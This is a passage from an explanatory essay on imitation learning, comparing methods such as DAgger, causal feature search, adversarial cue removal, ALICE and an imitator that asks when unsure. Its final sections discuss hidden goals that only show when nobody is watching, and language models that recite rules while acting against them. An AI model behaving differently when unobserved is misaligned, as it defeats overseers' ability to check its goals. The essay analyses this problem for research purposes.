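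In more recent theory, the gap between cloning and asking is smaller. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one most engineers use. It assumes the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the imitator can express the demonstrator's rule. For a given number of demonstrations, the imitator's shortfall relative to the demonstrator then grows only in proportion to $T$, and asking cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues accept that asking probably helps in practice and that the theory is too coarse to show why. Their conditions resemble the ones under which Spencer and colleagues expect cloning to succeed, and an imitator that misreads the light doesn't meet them.

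### Asking where the candidates disagree

DAgger can require the demonstrator to answer many questions, and the answers can be hard to give. When the task is driving, a person has to name the right steering angle at speed, for a car that doesn't respond to it. De Haan and colleagues therefore used their questions only to find out which of the imitator's inputs cause the demonstrator's actions.

If there are $n$ features and each may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ candidate sets of causes. The lamp and the pedestrian give four: neither, either one alone, or both. Thirty features give over a billion, too many for a separate policy each, so the researchers train one network to play the part of all of them. For each training example they draw a set at random and write it as a list $G$ of ones and zeros. They then blank out the features that are not in the set:

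$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists. The network $f$ also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish a blanked feature from one whose actual value is zero. After training, setting $G$ to "lamp only" produces the lamp driver, and setting it to "pedestrian only" produces a policy that brakes for pedestrians.

The next task is to find the right $G$. In the first version of the search, the network acts with randomly drawn sets while a program records the situations it reaches. The program measures how much the candidates disagree in each situation $x$:

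$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_G(x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mix}}(x)\right)\right]$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average over all candidates. With two candidates, $D$ is 0 if both give braking a probability of 0.95, and about 0.49 if one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05. The demonstrator answers questions only about the situations with the highest scores, and the search then favors the sets whose policies match the answers. Running the candidates helps produce those situations. For example, a policy that brakes for no reason lights the lamp on an empty road, which careful drivers seldom do.

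The second version runs the candidates and favors those that earn more reward, so it needs no demonstrator. To avoid trying a billion sets of features, it gives each feature a single weight and estimates the weights from the rewards. This assumes that a feature helps or harms by about the same amount regardless of which others are present.

When the previous action was planted among the inputs on MountainCar and Hopper, both versions of the search identified the true causes. After some tens of runs, the search by reward brought the imitators' performance close to that of imitators without the planted cue. The search by questions closed only part of the gap, but it used very few questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to reach similar rewards. In the three Atari games, the search by reward improved every imitator and removed the harm done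 by the planted digit in Pong and UpNDown. The search by questions was ineffective in these games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect proxy for reward. In Pong, a policy that agrees with the demonstrator in nearly every frame might still miss the ball.

The more successful search used the Pong score, which is information about the goal that didn't come from the demonstrator's choices. The search therefore can't show that the goal was recoverable from those choices. It also doesn't give the imitator the goal. The policy it selects is still a fixed clone that responds to the ball and ignores the digit, and it would play the same way if the rules changed so that missing the ball earned points.

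Both versions also need each input to represent a separate feature. For the games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with one aspect of the scene in each. This worked well in Pong, where varying the numbers that the search had classed as irrelevant changed the digit in the redrawn image but not the ball or paddles. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each number contained some of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the search by reward, and from −140 to −165 with questions (closer to zero is better). *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes learning such separate features as challenging in practice, and almost impossible without building in assumptions.

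### Removing a cue that the designers know

Wen and colleagues avoid the search by specifying in advance that the previous action is the false cue. Their method for removing it raised the reward on all six of their simulated robots. The method splits the imitator into an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of internal features $e_t$, and a decoder, which turns these features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

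Hiding the previous action completely would go too far. A driver waiting at a red light is braking now and was braking a moment ago, so features that revealed nothing about the earlier action could not reveal the present one either. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the present action $a_t$. Training then raises the uncertainty

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

which hides only what the features reveal about the previous action beyond what the present one gives away. They also add noise to the features, so that only the most useful information gets through. The table compares the rewards with those from DAgger.

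| Task | Plain clone | Previous action removed | DAgger, 100 answers | DAgger, 1,000 answers | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Knowing the cue helped about as much as 100 answers, and much more on Walker2D. A thousand answers helped more than either, though only slightly more on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On the sixth robot, Humanoid, 500,000 answers raised the reward to only 812, compared with the demonstrator's 4,963. Wen and colleagues also ran de Haan's method on the four tasks where it was feasible. It got a lower reward than the plain clone on all four, and they attribute this to its failure to separate the features.

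Their own method didn't significantly improve performance when the inputs were images. It also works only against a cue that someone has already identified. If a robot had learned to choose its task from the camera angle, someone would have to suspect that cue and build a different adversary.

### Choosing how a run begins

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for false cues without knowing them beforehand, questioning the demonstrator or using rewards. Their method relies on control over how a run starts, which engineers usually have. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, they place the cart and pole at random and let the demonstrator continue from there. The method keeps an observed feature only if some aspect of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the demonstrator's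 first few actions, and it blanks out the other features.

The start of a run is special because there is no history yet, whereas a few steps in, nearly everything is correlated with everything else. The researchers planted a colored square whose color showed the previous action. During a run, that color is correlated with the pole's angle, since the angle led to the action. At a random start the color is unrelated to the angle, and the method correctly masked the square. The resulting imitator did much better than a plain clone and came close to one for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. Results were similar for a robot arm with a different planted cue, though a gap remained.

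Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never masks a true cause, given unlimited runs and several assumptions, one of which is that the demonstrator follows the same rule at every moment. The method can still keep a false cue. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow, because the shadow depends on where the pedestrian stands, and that position affects the driver's braking. The method doesn't question the demonstrator, but it needs demonstrations from starting points the experimenter picked, which comes close to asking. With a human driver, some of those starting points would be too dangerous.

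### Reweighting the recordings with a simulator

With a simulator and a fixed set of recordings, engineers can do without new demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues call their approach ALICE. In its simplest form, it multiplies the loss on each recorded frame by a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)}\;\ell(\pi(s), a)\right]$$

The fraction compares how often the imitator and the demonstrator reach situation $s$, and $\ell$ is the loss on that frame. This correction gives the one frame where the driver changes pedals a weight of 40.

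ALICE's weights depend on the imitator, which is itself trained with those weights, so ALICE works in rounds, as DAgger does. In each round it runs the current imitator in the simulator, computes the weights, adds the weighted losses to those of earlier rounds and trains again. The earlier losses are still needed because once the imitator responds to the light, it no longer sits at green, and the newest weights alone would give the copycat a low loss again.

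The extra cost is then at most $uT(\epsilon + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights. This nearly matches DAgger's guarantee without asking the demonstrator any more questions, but it holds only while the imitator stays in situations that the demonstrator also enters. Spencer and colleagues could not show that ALICE beats plain cloning on the standard tasks because those tasks were too easy, so the support for ALICE comes mainly from the proof.

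### Corrections from an operator

The takeovers that train the correction module of Guo and colleagues are answers that the operator volunteers while the robot stays in use. A short piece of algebra shows why the module must not receive the robot model's intended action, $a_b$. Let $x$ be the images and the arm's position, $a_h$ the operator's action, and $\Delta(a_b, x)$ the correction from a module that does see $a_b$. Its error is

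$$\Delta(a_b, x) - (a_h - a_b) = \left[a_b + \Delta(a_b, x)\right] - a_h$$

The right side is the error of an ordinary clone whose output is the expression in brackets. Conversely, the module can reproduce any clone $f$ by outputting $f - a_b$, which it can compute because $a_b$ is one of its inputs. Learning a correction is therefore equivalent to ordinary cloning, with the same solutions and the same lowest loss.

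Suppose the robot model's output would move the gripper 10 millimeters to the right, where the operator moves it 8. If a module receives the 10 as input, it can subtract it, but then it has to learn the 8 from the images. Without that input, it only has to learn to shift the gripper 2 millimeters to the left, which is easier if the robot model tends to make the same mistake. In the final design, the module receives the length of the robot model's planned step but not its direction.

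On a real arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, the robot model alone succeeded in 3 of 30 trials (10.0%). After two hours of takeovers, the module raised this to 16 of 30 (53.3%). When the researchers added the same takeovers to the training data and retrained the whole model, a variant of DAgger, it succeeded in 20.0% of trials. These differences are large for 30 trials, but they don't isolate the effect of hiding $a_b$, because the two methods differ in many other ways. The researchers' simulated test with the soft pad is better evidence for that effect.

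Takeovers are also more ambiguous than the demonstrator's answers in DAgger. While the operator does nothing, the training procedure treats the module's output as correct, whether the operator is satisfied or has looked away.

### An imitator with a rule for when to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make the timing of questions part of the imitator itself. Their imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrators, each a complete policy with a weight for how plausible it is, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the real one. At each step it considers the set $\Pi_\alpha$ of policies that are still plausible enough; a smaller threshold $\alpha$ keeps more of them. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

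$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. Suppose two policies are plausible. One brakes with probability 0.9 and uses the throttle with probability 0.1, while the other brakes with probability 0.6 and uses the throttle with probability 0.4. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6, uses the throttle with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If both policies braked with probability 0.9, the imitator would never ask.

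Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator fewer questions over time. They also prove that if an event would be very unlikely under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator stays below a limit. This holds even in a world that never restarts, where damage can be permanent, but it requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the imitator's list of candidates.

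In the toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible agents. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, and none of the clients left.

This is attractive as a safety measure, but the imitator is designed to match the demonstrator's actions, ideally including the mistakes. Cohen and colleagues distinguish their work from attempts to pursue the same goals as the demonstrator. The imitator also asks only when plausible demonstrators would act differently. If two plausible demonstrators would both brake, but for different reasons, the imitator brakes without asking.

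### Two goals that fit every answer

The demonstrator's answer about a situation rules out only the rules that predict a different action there. Suppose the imitator observes whether the light is red, whether a pedestrian is in the road, and whether the brake lamp is on. There are 8 possible situations and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for when to brake. The driver brakes for a red light or a pedestrian, and in the recordings the lamp is on exactly when the driver brakes, so the recordings cover only 4 of the situations. That leaves $2^4 = 16$ rules that fit the recordings, including the lamp driver's rule of braking exactly when the lamp is on.

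Each answer about a missing situation halves the number of remaining rules, and four answers leave only the driver's own. The first answer rules out the lamp driver, because in every missing situation the lamp is lit when the driver wouldn't brake or dark when the driver would. The four answers are enough for someone who wants to match the driver's choices, at least as far as these three features go.

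One driver might follow that rule because they want nobody hurt, and a second because they want to avoid blame. Either driver loses 5 points for the delay if they brake. The first always loses 1,000 points for hitting someone, but the second loses 1,000 only if somebody finds out. With a green light, they behave as follows.

| Situation | Wants nobody hurt | Wants no blame |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road, someone will know | Drives on | Drives on |
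| Pedestrian ahead, someone will know | Brakes | Brakes |
| Empty road, nobody will know | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrian ahead, nobody will know | Brakes | Drives on |

Whoever asks a question learns the answer, so every answer about a real choice belongs to the first two rows, where the drivers agree. Even when asked "What would you do if nobody could ever find out?", the second driver also says "brake", because saying "drive on" would itself invite blame. The engineers therefore can't tell the two goals apart by asking questions, however many they ask. A hidden camera might distinguish them, but that would mean observing the driver without asking.

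The imitator's own goal, if it has one, raises a similar problem. Asking the demonstrator questions can't give evidence against the imitator being a matcher, because a matcher aims to give whatever answer the demonstrator gives. Asking may reduce the demonstrator's mistakes, because a driver who studies a foggy image at leisure could spot a pedestrian they would have missed on the road. But a matcher would then learn to match the more careful answers, so engineers have to test the imitator itself to tell whether it is a matcher or a protector.

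### Asking why

Engineers could also ask the driver for reasons. In the example with three features, "I never look at the lamp" cuts the 256 possible rules to 16, whereas an answer about one situation leaves 128. Combined with the recordings, this reason leaves only the driver's own rule. Identifying that rule without the reason took four more answers. A reason can also cover situations that would be too dangerous to stage.

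This works only if the demonstrator knows the reason and reports it truthfully. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a travel agent chooses restaurants by intuition and couldn't write down the probabilities behind the choices. Such a person can answer "What would you do?" much better than "Why?" Some researchers instead record where the demonstrator looks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to direct an imitator to the relevant parts of the image, and reports that this improves an existing method that hides random objects from the imitator. Gaze can show that the driver attended to the pedestrian and not to the lamp, but it doesn't reveal the goal, because a driver who fears blame watches the pedestrian just as closely.

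If asked why they brake, the same driver would say "so that nobody gets hurt". That is a statement about a goal, and it is harder to check than a statement about features, because engineers can test for features by lighting the lamp on an empty road and seeing whether the driver brakes. They can check a statement about goals only where different goals lead to different actions, which in this example happens only when the driver believes nobody will find out.

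Even a true answer helps only if it affects what the imitator does, and language models can recite a rule while choosing against it. A stated reason may be most useful for choosing the next question. If the driver says the pedestrian was the reason, the engineers know to ask what the driver would do with a pedestrian present and the lamp dark, and with no pedestrian and the lamp lit. If the answers contradict the stated reason, the engineers learn this before training an imitator on that reason.
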